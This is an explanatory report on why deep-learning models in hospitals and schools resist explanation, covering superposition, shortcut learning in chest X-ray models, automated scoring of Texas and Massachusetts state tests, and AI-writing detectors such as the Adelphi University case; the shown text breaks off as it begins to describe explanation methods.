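# The black-box problem in clinical and educational AI: what explanations can deliver, and whether interpretable models should be required

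## What is the black-box problem, and why do deep-learning decisions resist explanation?

The black-box problem is the difficulty of saying why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. A model is a black box if people cannot follow how it gets from input to output in terms they can use, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. Most of the models that raise the problem today come from deep learning, which uses neural networks that pass data through many layers of simple numerical units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units, called weights or parameters, until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Hospitals use such models to read scans and predict which patients will deteriorate, while schools and testing companies use them to score essays and estimate what students know. The outputs are often accurate, and for some purposes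 that is enough. The problem arises when someone has to act on an output, answer for it or contest it, and wants to know what it was based on.

### A flagged scan and an essay with a zero

Suppose software flags a mammogram as suspicious. A radiologist who flagged the same image could point to a cluster of calcium specks or a mass with a ragged edge, and a colleague could look at the same spot and disagree. The software returns a number, say 0.87, and perhaps a box around part of the breast. One could account for that number in full by listing how the software multiplied pixel values by weights, summed the results, and passed them on to be multiplied again, millions of times, until it reached 0.87, which is above the hospital's alarm threshold of 0.5. That account would be accurate, but nobody could use it. Imaging software, not all of it deep learning, dominates medical AI. Applied Radiation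 Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026) reports that 1,039 imaging tools are on the US Food and Drug Administration's list of AI devices, nearly 80% of the total.

Since December 2023, Texas has used an automated engine to score most of the written answers on STAAR, its standardized school tests. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, a technical report on the reading and language arts tests, the engine alone determined the score for about 72% of 9.69 million answers that spring. Some of its zeros are easy to explain. The engine gives zero to an essay of eight words or fewer, and to one that copies 80% of its text from the passage or the question. A teacher can state either rule to a student, who can then check the essay against it. Depending on the grade, between 3.0% and 9.6% of essays were too short.

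Other zeros come from a statistical model. The essay rubric has two traits, Ideas and Conventions, and for each trait the engine runs two models, one fitted to the scores of a first human reader and one to the scores of a second. It combines their probabilities into a probability for every possible sum of the two readers' scores, then awards the most likely sum. A zero therefore means that two trained readers would most probably have given zero. This doesn't tell a student what was wrong with the essay, such as a missing introduction or an undeveloped idea, both of which the rubric lets a human reader penalize. The engine also attaches a confidence value to each score, and answers with low confidence go to a person, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). But the confidence value estimates how likely a human score is to match, so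 it doesn't give a reason for the score either.

Zeros on written answers rose across Texas in December 2023, as soon as the new scoring engine was introduced. A superintendent told The Texas Tribune (2024) that the district could not tell whether the test question or the engine was at fault. The agency offered two other explanations. Only a blank answer earned a zero before the 2023 redesign, and students who retake a test perform differently from those taking it for the first time. Both explanations are plausible, but the zeros alone are not enough to tell whether they or a faulty engine caused the rise.

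Families could pay $50 to have a person rescore a test. Scores changed on 28% of the roughly 21,600 reading tests that districts had submitted from a single school year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests*. Districts choose which tests to submit, so that share is not an estimate of the scoring engine's error rate. The engine is still in use. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune described it as scoring short and extended answers, with people reviewing at least a quarter of them.

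### The systems in use

The black-box problem affects risk scores that hospitals run on patient records, as well as image readers and essay scorers. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) describes early-warning models for sepsis, acute kidney injury and acute lung injury. It also describes the Hypotension Prediction Index, a commercial product that forecasts drops in blood pressure from the shape of the arterial pressure wave. The index uses variables selected from millions of candidates, and no straightforward physiological explanation connects them to the forecast.

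In education, *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (2025) lists the Graduate Record Examination, the TOEFL English test and the Advanced Placement exams among the tests that use automated scoring. Tutoring software relies on knowledge tracing, which uses a student's past answers to estimate what the student knows and will answer correctly next. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) does this with a small model with named parameters, and *Identifiability of a dissipative knowledge-dynamics model* (2026) notes that tutoring systems still run it in production. Deep knowledge tracing (DKT) uses a neural network instead. *Trustworthy Intelligent Education*, a survey by Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026), also covers models that predict disengagement and dropout, automated graders and assistants for teachers. Schools also use detectors that estimate whether a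 machine wrote a passage. They use general language models such as ChatGPT too, which can generate a fluent rationale for a grade on request, whether or not it matches what produced the grade.

### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

People call all of these opaque, and they mean at least three things by it, with different cures.

Secrecy is the simplest source of opacity. A vendor withholds the weights, the training data or the list of inputs, and a contract, a regulator or a court could force it to disclose them. In Texas, for example, the agency lists the kinds of feature the engine uses (syntax, spelling, sentence variation, the meaning of the response) but does not describe the engine as a deep network. An outsider therefore cannot tell how much of the opacity would go away if the vendor published everything.

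A model is also opaque to users who lack the training to understand it. A parent who doesn't know what a coefficient is can't follow a formula with twelve of them, but an afternoon's teaching or a better display would make it understandable. In *Explainable AI in education*, a report for the European Commission, Bellas, Ooge and colleagues (2025) group users by their level of training. They count patients, students and teachers as novices, physicians and educational researchers as advanced users, and only people who build models or explanation methods as experts.

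Complexity is the hardest cause of opacity to remove, because it remains even when experts have full access to a model. DKT is a good test of this because its design and standard data sets for it are public. Ding and Larson (2021), in *On the Interpretability of Deep Learning Based Models for Knowledge Tracing*, trained their own copies of the network and could log every internal number at every step. They already had everything a disclosure law could have given them, and the skill to use it, but they still had to run experiments on the network to find out what it was tracking.

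### Some terms

An interpretable model is built so that a person can follow how it reaches each output. Abgrall and colleagues give decision trees and linear regression as examples. If a tree splits patients first by blood lactate and then by blood pressure, a clinician can follow the branches to see the reason for any patient's result. Interpretability comes in degrees, and some researchers define it for a particular task. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* (2025) counts a knowledge-tracing model as interpretable if it explicitly estimates each student's ability in each skill at each moment. Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) meets this definition, but deep knowledge tracing (DKT) does not.

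A post hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. It can be local, covering one output (why this essay got a zero), or global, covering the model's behaviour over all its inputs (what tends to raise an essay's score).

Faithfulness, which some researchers call fidelity, is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, as opposed to how convincing it sounds. Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) measure it in *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*. They trained six essay scorers on a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language software. The scorers agreed strongly with human scores (between about .78 and .89 on a scale where 1 is perfect), but this agreement did not show which qualities of writing drove the scores. So they fitted separate models to imitate the transformers'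 scores from 61 readable features, such as sentence length and vocabulary. The best imitations reproduced between 81% and 95% of the variation in those scores and could not explain the rest. Even a near-perfect imitation may compute the same scores differently, so Hemenway and Wolfe warn against treating their features as the transformer's decision process. Faithfulness is usually easier to achieve locally, around one essay, than globally, across all essays.

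AUC, a performance measure used throughout this report, is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. For example, if a knowledge-tracing model has an AUC of 0.80, and we randomly pick one question that a student got right and one that a student got wrong, there is an 80% chance that the model gave the higher prediction to the one answered correctly. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

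### Who wants a reason

Abgrall and colleagues cite a survey in which 71% of intensive care professionals either disagreed that AI can be used reliably for decisions in their units or were unsure. Ordinary wariness of anything new and distrust of black boxes may each partly explain this. Clinicians want explanations that are clinically relevant, above all ones that identify a factor treatment can change, because they will answer for the decision. An engineer debugging the same model wants to understand its inner workings. Patients need enough information to give or refuse consent. For example, a woman deciding on a biopsy after a flagged mammogram has a real interest in knowing whether the flag was based on a visible mass or on something nobody can point to.

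In schools, what people need from an explanation is just as varied. Bellas and colleagues stress that teachers must account for their use of AI to students, parents and administrators, and that an explanation should help students plan their own learning. Their example of a good explanation for a student is roughly "the quiz scores point to trouble with factoring, so review this chapter by Friday". An auditor instead wants a record of how the system reached its conclusions, which an outsider can check for errors and bias, and the name of whoever is responsible.

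No single explanation is likely to satisfy all of them. An auditor can use a complete log of the calculation to rerun it, but the log is useless to the patient. The advice about factoring might help a student even if the model based its estimate on something else, but it would mislead an auditor who took it as the model's reason. Faithfulness matters most to people who have to catch the model's errors.

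### Why the internals do not read as reasons

Early essay scorers used features that people had chosen. Project Essay Grade, in the 1960s, used features such as word count and patterns of syntax, so each weight applied to something people could name. A deep network learns its own intermediate features. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce error on the examples, and nothing in that process favors units that match concepts people have words for.

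Khajah, Lindsey and Mozer (2016), in *How Deep is Knowledge Tracing?*, describe the layers of an image classifier as a series of transformations that make features less sensitive to lighting and position and more sensitive to what the objects are. They thought interpreting individual weights and units was "pretty much impossible". Models of medical images present the same difficulty. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (2026) notes that these models store information in abstract features, though researchers have since had some success in interpreting parts of that internal activity.

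A concept can also be spread across many units. On the usual account, a layer's activity is a list of numbers, one per unit, and a feature of the input corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. If features 1, 2 and so on are present with strengths x₁, x₂, …, and have directions W₁, W₂, …, the layer's activity is the sum x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + …. For example, the direction for fluid around the lung might have a component of 0.5 on one unit, −0.3 on another, 0.8 on a third and smaller amounts on two hundred more. Anyone who inspects a single unit would then see only part of the fluid signal, mixed with parts of the signals for other features.

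A single unit in a network often serves several unrelated features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a unit polysemantic. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that the network stores more features than it has units by giving them slightly overlapping directions.

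In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how small networks store more features than they have dimensions. They trained a network to compress five features, some more important than others, into two numbers and then recover them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

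A network can store five features in two numbers by representing each feature as an arrow pointing to a corner of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring arrows are 72 degrees apart and overlap by cos 72°, or about 0.31, while arrows two steps apart overlap by cos 144°, or about −0.81. When one feature is fully present, the readouts for its two neighbours are therefore 0.31 and those for the other two are −0.81, even though all four features are absent. Setting negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and subtracting a small constant beforehand can remove the 0.31. The scheme fails only when several features are present at once. If each feature is present 10% of the time, independently of the rest, two or more occur together in about 8% of inputs, compared with about 81% if each is present half the time. Sharing therefore causes few errors when features are rare. But each of the two numbers carries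 at least four of the five features, so neither can be labelled with a single meaning.

Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear which findings from toy networks generalize to real ones. Polysemantic units, however, have been observed in real networks, and superposition is a proposed explanation for them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), most units in modern transformers are polysemantic, although cleanly interpretable units can exist in the same layer. *MedSAE* (2025) applies the same idea to a model of chest X-rays. In theory, rare features are the most likely to share units. This suggests that rare medical findings, which are often the ones clinicians most want explained, may be especially likely to share units too. A network might still give a rare finding a clean direction if training penalized errors on it heavily enough.

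Deep-learning decisions are also harder to explain when individual inputs mean nothing on their own. In a risk score that takes age, lactate and blood pressure, each input already has a meaning, so "the lactate was high" could be a reason for the score. The brightness of a single pixel in an image is not evidence of anything, and if the patient stands two centimetres to the left, the same pixel shows different tissue. The relevant information lies in arrangements of thousands of pixels, so even an exact list of each pixel's contribution is not yet a finding. Sound waves and pressure traces have the same problem. DKT does not, because its inputs are plain facts such as "got a fractions question right". Its opacity comes entirely from how the model processes them.

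### A network small enough to check by hand

Interactions between inputs are the remaining cause, and arithmetic shows them best. Consider a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present), and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2·h₂

The max(0, …) is the clipping step again, a standard component of deep networks. Only four inputs are possible.

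| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output y is 1 when exactly one input is present. Switching x₁ on raises y from 0 to 1 when x₂ is absent but lowers it from 1 to 0 when x₂ is present, even though the weights are the same. The effect reverses because h₂ stays at zero until both inputs are present. When x₂ is absent, x₁ acts only through h₁, which adds 1 to y. When x₂ is present, switching x₁ on still adds 1 through h₁ but also subtracts 2 through h₂, so the net effect is −1.

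So no single weight explains the model's output, and a simple summary of the inputs' effects doesn't either. The average effect of x₁ over the two cases is zero. The best straight-line fit to the table gives both inputs a weight of zero and always predicts 0.5. Someone who relied on that fit would wrongly conclude that x₁ and x₂ are irrelevant, even though the model's output depends entirely on them.

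This network is still fully interpretable. Anyone can read the table, name the units ("how many are present" and "both are present") and state the rule in a sentence. A two-step decision tree can also express this interaction. Interactions become hard for people to follow only when there are many of them. Each extra yes-or-no input doubles the table, so 20 inputs need 1,048,576 rows and 30 need more than a billion. A real network has thousands of units switching on and off in combinations, its units have no names, and many of them serve several functions at once.

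### From two hundred parameters to a quarter of a million

The knowledge-tracing models BKT and DKT do the same job on the same data but differ greatly in size. BKT has four parameters per skill: the probabilities that the student already knew the skill, learns it at each practice, guesses correctly, or slips. For 50 skills that makes 200 numbers, and a teacher could question any of them. Khajah and colleagues count roughly 250,000 parameters in DKT with 200 hidden units, the size its inventors used.

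Each of the network's 200 hidden units is a memory cell with four sets of incoming connections. Each set takes 100 inputs (50 skills, right or wrong), the outputs of all 200 hidden units and one constant. That makes 200 × 4 × 301, or 240,800 weights, and the output layer adds 10,050, for a total of 250,850. This is a very small network by current standards, since language models have billions of parameters.

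A model's opacity depends on its structure as well as its number of parameters, as Bellas and colleagues rightly point out. A table of 250,000 separate entries would be tedious to read but not hard to understand. In DKT, though, every hidden unit feeds into every other at the next step, so no one can state the effect of one weight apart from the rest. *Does Interpretability of Knowledge Tracing Models Support Teacher Decision Making?* finds no immediate way to extract an estimate of ability from the network's internal state. DKT does output a predicted chance of success for every skill, and a dashboard could show those predictions as 50 bars that look just like BKT's.

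Ding and Larson's experiments suggest that such bars would be misleading. They gave a trained DKT model the answers of an imaginary student who got 100 questions right on a single skill, and did this for three randomly chosen skills. The network's internal state started in a different place for each skill but converged on nearly the same one. After 20 correct answers in one skill, the network predicted success in most of the others. Ding and Larson concluded that DKT tracks something like general ability rather than mastery of each skill. Occasionally a correct answer lowered the predictions for other skills, which makes little sense as an account of learning.

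DKT also relied on the order of the questions. When Ding and Larson spread out each student's answers while keeping the order within each skill, its AUC on one widely used data set fell from 0.82 to 0.72. They regard this as a flaw, because three wrong answers in one skill should not count against a student in the next. Khajah and colleagues had treated the same tendency as a real signal, since a student who has just failed a question through distraction is probably still distracted. They also found that accuracy on earlier skills correlates with accuracy on the next one (0.39). Tracking general ability is therefore a sound way to predict answers, though it is a poor way to decide whether a child needs more work on fractions. Both readings are reasonable, and AUC cannot be used to choose between them.

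Ding and Larson set the recurrent part of DKT (the memory cells and their connections) to random values and trained only the final layer, which turns the internal state into predictions. On six data sets, this version's AUC was within 0.02 or 0.03 of the fully trained network's. It scored 0.79 against 0.82 on the data set just mentioned, and 0.67 against 0.70 on EdNet, which has millions of student interactions. Their explanation is that a random network spreads the answer histories across a space with so many dimensions that a simple final layer can separate them fairly well.

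How close the two versions came depends somewhat on the measure. The random version had a lower squared correlation between predictions and answers, 0.26 against 0.31 and 0.08 against 0.11, so training the recurrent part did improve the predictions. But the random version's hidden units were noise by construction, so none of them stands for anything, and a school that judged the model by its AUC would have seen almost nothing wrong.

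## What errors have opaque models hidden in hospitals and schools?

A deep network can score well for the wrong reason, and its test results may not reveal this. Often it has learned a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the condition or skill being assessed. The best-documented shortcuts are in chest X-ray models. The school cases are less clear-cut, and involve a software fault, disputed essay scores and accusations of cheating. An interpretable model would have helped with some of these problems but not others, depending on whether opacity caused the error, delayed its discovery or only made it hard to challenge.

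### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 in external validation, which used X-rays from Indiana, a source that had supplied no training data.

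The network's AUC on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH patients was also odd, because it was higher than on either group alone (0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH).

Combining X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH made the task easier because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's carried a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without using the images, gives an AUC of about 0.86. About 91% of the pneumonia cases came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the X-rays without pneumonia came from NIH. In a random pair of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without, this ranking therefore puts the pneumonia case higher about 73% of the time (0.91 × 0.80). In another 25% of pairs, both X-rays come from the same place, and these ties count as half. Zech and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.861 for this ranking on their test set.

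A second network, trained only to identify where an X-ray came from, was correct for more than 99.9% of images from NIH and Mount Sinai. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify its source.

This doesn't prove that the pneumonia network used the same information. To test that, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between them. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on patients from those hospitals and 0.732 on patients from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on patients from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on patients from Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough because there were only 39 pneumonia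 cases there, but the rise at Mount Sinai and NIH is hard to explain unless the network was using the hospital as a clue.

The data caused this error, and the network's opacity made it harder to find. A simple formula with "hospital" among its inputs would have exploited the same difference, but anyone reading the formula would have seen the word. Nobody had entered the hospital as an input here, and the network inferred it from the pixels. Within Mount Sinai, for example, a network could distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. The emergency department used machines from a different manufacturer, and the archive stored their images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images themselves. The study simulated a screening task, so no patient's care depended on it.

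### COVID-19 models and the letter in the corner

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built COVID-19 detectors the same way as several published ones. The positive examples were 408 X-rays gathered from journal figures and websites, and the negative examples were 112,120 X-rays from NIH. Any consistent difference between the two collections, such as lettering or cropping, was therefore a clue to the diagnosis. When the networks were tested on X-rays from other hospitals, their predictive performance fell by half.

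The researchers used saliency maps, overlays marking the regions that most influenced an output, to see what the networks had learned. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the edges of the image, arrows left over from publication, and the laterality marker, a letter that shows which side of the body is which. As a second check, the researchers trained other networks to make a negative X-ray look positive and vice versa. These networks changed the haziness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the laterality markers too.

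Both methods identified features the model might be using, which the researchers then tested directly. When they swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the negative image and fell for the positive one. The change was significantly greater than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

Explanation methods were useful here because the researchers could use them to decide what to test. DeGrave and colleagues go further and call explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use. Their best argument is that some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. Networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in external data, so a model that exploits either might pass external validation. External validation catches many problems, as it did with Epic's widely used sepsis model, but it can't show that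 a model uses the right evidence.

DeGrave and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, a much simpler model, to features that a ready-made network had extracted from the images. Its performance dropped at least as much at new hospitals, so the complexity of the final model was not the cause. Better data may help more than a simpler model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. Curation does not guarantee that a model will work at new hospitals, though. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks on X-rays from a single region of Spain, expecting fewer shortcuts, and those also performed badly elsewhere.

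At least one of the faulty models, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, according to Imaging Technology News, though it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was "rare or nonexistent".

### A priest's visit

Shortcuts also turn up in patient records. Abgrall and colleagues describe a model by Deasy and co-workers that predicted deaths in intensive care from a very large number of unscreened variables. A closer look showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor of imminent death.

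Priest visits are associated with death because priests come when families or staff already expect one, so the model's predictions partly repeated the staff's own judgment. If the hospital changed its visiting arrangements, the predictions could change even though the patients' condition had not. Abgrall and colleagues warn that staff might then act too slowly or intervene unnecessarily, but they don't report that this happened. An older pneumonia model had a similar flaw. It rated asthma as protective because hospitals treated asthmatic patients more intensively.

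This shortcut was much easier to recognise than the ones in X-rays, because people already understand the phrase "priest's visit". The model's opacity hid the problem only until someone checked which variables mattered. A reader would have seen it at once in an interpretable model with a short list of inputs, but could easily have missed it in a list of thousands.

### Chest drains in newer models

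Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. A model that learns to spot the tube will find patients already diagnosed and treated, and may miss new emergency patients who still need a diagnosis. One network detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.940 on X-rays with drains and 0.770 on those without.

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the same weakness in MedCLIP, a model trained on images and medical text. They attached 17 small classifiers along its image network to see how its predictions developed. The final classifier's AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a far smaller gap than in the earlier network. But even among patients without a collapsed lung, confidence in the later stages was higher when a drain was present. Artificial shortcuts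 that researchers had planted in earlier experiments, such as a red square, also showed up late in the network.

Pedersen and colleagues describe these as signs of shortcuts, which seems about right, since their labels were unreliable. They examined five suspicious images labelled "no drain" and found a drain in three. A second collection contained an X-ray of a skull labelled with lung diseases. Labelling errors like these can hide a real difference as easily as they can create a false one. They also cite an earlier study in which six models of this type all did better on X-rays with drains.

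Other recent papers also report that the problem persists. *RoentMod* (2025) altered real X-rays and found signs that state-of-the-art models trained to detect many conditions at once may use shortcuts. It suggests that such training can teach a model to use one finding as a proxy for another. Adding data does not necessarily help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes shortcut learning in medical AI as well established, but its mechanism inside the networks as still unexplained. None of this work shows how many products now in clinical use depend on a shortcut.

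### The Massachusetts zero that should have been a six

Most of what outsiders know about errors in automated essay scoring comes from complaints and rescoring, and no public experiment has been as direct as DeGrave's swapped markers. In July 2025 an elementary school teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, noticed that some pupils' scores on the state's MCAS test did not fit their essays. The district's assistant superintendent, Wendy Crocker-Roberge, reread three of the essays. One score was off by one point, another by two, and the third went from zero to six out of seven, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap*.

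The state found that about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, fewer than one in 500, had wrong scores, and its contractor had them rescored. The state blamed a temporary technical issue. If that is correct, the errors don't show how well the model judges writing. Even a simple, transparent scoring rule would give a zero if a software fault sent it a blank page instead of the essay.

Massachusetts already had people score 10% of the essays as a check. If that tenth was a random sample, it would have included about 140 of the faulty scores among 75,000. Readers often differ by a point or so, so 140 errors are easy to overlook unless someone searches for large gaps. The teacher could find the problem from the essays and scores alone, without an explanation of the model. Opacity may still have delayed the discovery, because a zero without a reason looks the same whether the essay is bad or the software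 has failed. The errors came to light because the state routinely sends districts preliminary results and gives them time to report discrepancies.

### What rescoring in Texas can and cannot show

In 2025, Dallas asked Texas to have people rescore 5,420 STAAR tests, and 35% received higher scores, according to News-Journal. The superintendent saw a pattern, as about 43% of more than 4,600 tests submitted the year before had also gained points.

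But Dallas picked those tests itself, and it had a reason to pick carefully, since a district pays the $50 fee only when a score doesn't improve. Suppose a second reader would raise 500 of a district's 10,000 tests, or 5%. If its staff submit the 1,000 that look most unfairly marked, and these include 350 of the 500, the district will report that 35% went up, seven times the true rate. Another district with a true rate of 20% might report the same 35% because its staff were worse at picking.

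The process also reveals only scores that were too low, because Texas never lowers a score on review. By July 2025, rescoring had changed the results of nearly 6,200 of more than 3 million reading tests statewide, or about 0.2%. That figure is a minimum for the error rate, because it leaves out errors in tests that nobody rescored through this process.

Not all the changed scores came from the engine. A state official told another district that rescoring requests covered answers first scored by people as well as by machine, and two human readers can also disagree. In July 2025, ruling against school districts that had sued over the test, Chief Justice Scott Brister made the related point that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

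The third-grade results are harder to dismiss. Scores rose on about 85% of the roughly 450 third-grade tests that Dallas submitted, and nearly 40% of the tests gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. Dallas could have produced a high share of increases by choosing carefully which tests to submit, but increases that large need another explanation. The cause may be the scoring engine, the question or the first human scores.

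The following year, 27,200 Texas students gained credit in a separate review of answers that the engine had not scored. The Texas Tribune reported that these were typed answers of a word, number or phrase. Content experts looked for answers that didn't fit the original scoring rules, and the agency gave the example of a student who wrote "ferst" instead of "first". Rules that anyone can read had therefore also denied students credit, and they affected far more students than the Massachusetts fault did.

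A random sample would give a much better estimate of how often the engine and people disagree, if the second reader didn't know the first score and could raise or lower it. Texas already has people check a random sample of answers. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine's scores differ too much from human scores. David DeMatthews, an education policy professor at the University of Texas, told the paper he found the rescoring results worrying but not decisive. He was more concerned that people would stop checking over time.

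Opacity makes a score harder to appeal, though these cases don't show that it made the scoring engine less accurate. A family can pay for a second score but isn't given reasons for the first one that it could dispute. At one Dallas high school, scores rose on 22 of the 59 tests submitted for rescoring, and seven students went from failing English to passing. The principal doubted that many of the school's mostly low-income families would have risked the $50 themselves.

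### AI-text detectors and the Newby case

A teacher can at least reread an essay to check its score. An AI-text detector's result is harder to check, because a passage may look the same whether a person or a machine wrote it. Older plagiarism software pointed to a matching source that both student and teacher could read. Plagiarism consultant Jonathan Bailey calls AI detectors "black boxes" for this reason in The College Fix's *Plagiarism expert warns of AI false positives following Adelphi University lawsuit*.

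In a 2023 test, seven AI-writing detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by non-native English writers. Critics still cite the result, including Goldbach (2026) in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. It was alarming, but it comes from early detectors and a small set of essays, so it can't be taken as the error rate of current products.

Even a low error rate produces many false accusations when a university checks everything. Washington State University ran 148,547 pieces of work through Turnitin's detector in autumn 2024. Turnitin claims a false-positive rate of 1–2%, which others dispute. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (Davis, 2026), a memo from the university's vice provost, calculates that a 1% rate would mean almost 1,485 false flags. That is slightly too high, because only human-written work can be falsely flagged, but the true number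 would still be large.

The reliability of an AI detector's flags depends on how many students used AI. For example, a detector might flag 1% of human-written essays and 80% of AI-written ones. If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 essays, the detector would flag 800 AI essays and 90 human ones, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If AI wrote only 100, it would flag 80 AI essays and 99 human ones, so more than half of the flags would be wrong. An instructor can't tell from the percentage the detector displays which case applies.

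In November 2024, Turnitin's detector gave a score of 100% for AI to a history essay by Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism at Adelphi University in New York. The professor gave the essay a zero and reported Newby. According to *Autistic Adelphi University Student Accused By Professor of Using AI to Cheat*, the violation report didn't explain how Turnitin had arrived at 100%. Newby denied using AI and said that a tutor from the university's support programme had helped. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, which both reportedly put the chance of AI authorship at 0%, but those scores were no easier to check than Turnitin's.

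Adelphi found Newby responsible, ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected an appeal. On January 28, 2026, a state trial judge overturned the finding and told the university to clear the student's record. Marber (2026), in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*, held that the finding had no valid basis. The professor had since sent Newby a message that weakened the accusation, and had expected the integrity office to decide for itself. Adelphi had also denied Newby an adviser and ignored the other detector results, and the same official issued the finding and handled the appeal.

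Marber ruled on the university's evidence and procedure, without deciding who wrote the essay or whether detectors work in general. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court found Newby had not used AI to cheat, but the decision doesn't go that far, and it remains unproven that the detector was wrong. Opacity made the accusation harder to contest, because the detector's report gave no reasons for the 100% score that Newby could rebut. A fair procedure could have prevented much of the harm even with the same software.

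In another case, which is still pending, a University of Michigan student sued in February 2026 over discipline for alleged AI use, arguing that writing traits related to a disability could look like AI output. Reason reported that the court's July ruling decided only that the student could not sue anonymously.

### Why universities are dropping detectors

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's detector in February 2026. Davis cites false positives and students' distress, and notes that students couldn't see the detector's report before their instructor did. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the university's hearing-board cases about AI ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the only evidence was a detector result. This isn't a false-positive rate, since some of those students may have used AI, but it does show that a detector score alone is weak evidence. The university bars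 any case that rests only on a detector.

Davis lists six other American research universities, including Berkeley and Michigan State, that have banned the detector's use in misconduct cases. *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools* (Mashabane, 2026) reports that some South African universities have stopped using detectors and many others no longer treat a result as conclusive. By October, AFP had reported on the trend in *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (2026).

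Human suspicion isn't a safe replacement. Davis points to research in which even experts wrongly flagged 4% or more of human writing, a higher error rate than Turnitin claims. Some Washington State faculty also objected to losing the tool mid-semester with little warning, according to the WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*.

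Some universities dropped Turnitin products because of concerns about how the company would use student work, rather than accuracy or missing reasons. Arcadia University let its detector contract lapse in June 2026 because new terms allowed Turnitin to develop AI products with student papers. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton will leave Turnitin altogether over a similar concern, although the company denies the accusation. Other institutions kept paying, including the California State University system, which spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, according to Local News Matters.

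## How do the common explanation methods work?

Turnitin's detector gave Orion Newby's essay a score of 100% without giving reasons. Post hoc explanation methods are meant to supply reasons afterwards, mostly by working out how a model's output changes when its input changes. The common ones are LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals. Each depends on settings that the finished chart or heat map doesn't show, and different settings can produce different explanations of the same output.

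Suppose a college uses a model to predict each student's risk of dropping out. One student has missed assignments and has low quiz scores. Anyone who can run the model can try all four combinations of these two problems:

| Missed assignments | Low quiz scores | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.10 |
| yes | no | 0.30 |
| no | yes | 0.20 |
| yes | yes | 0.70 |

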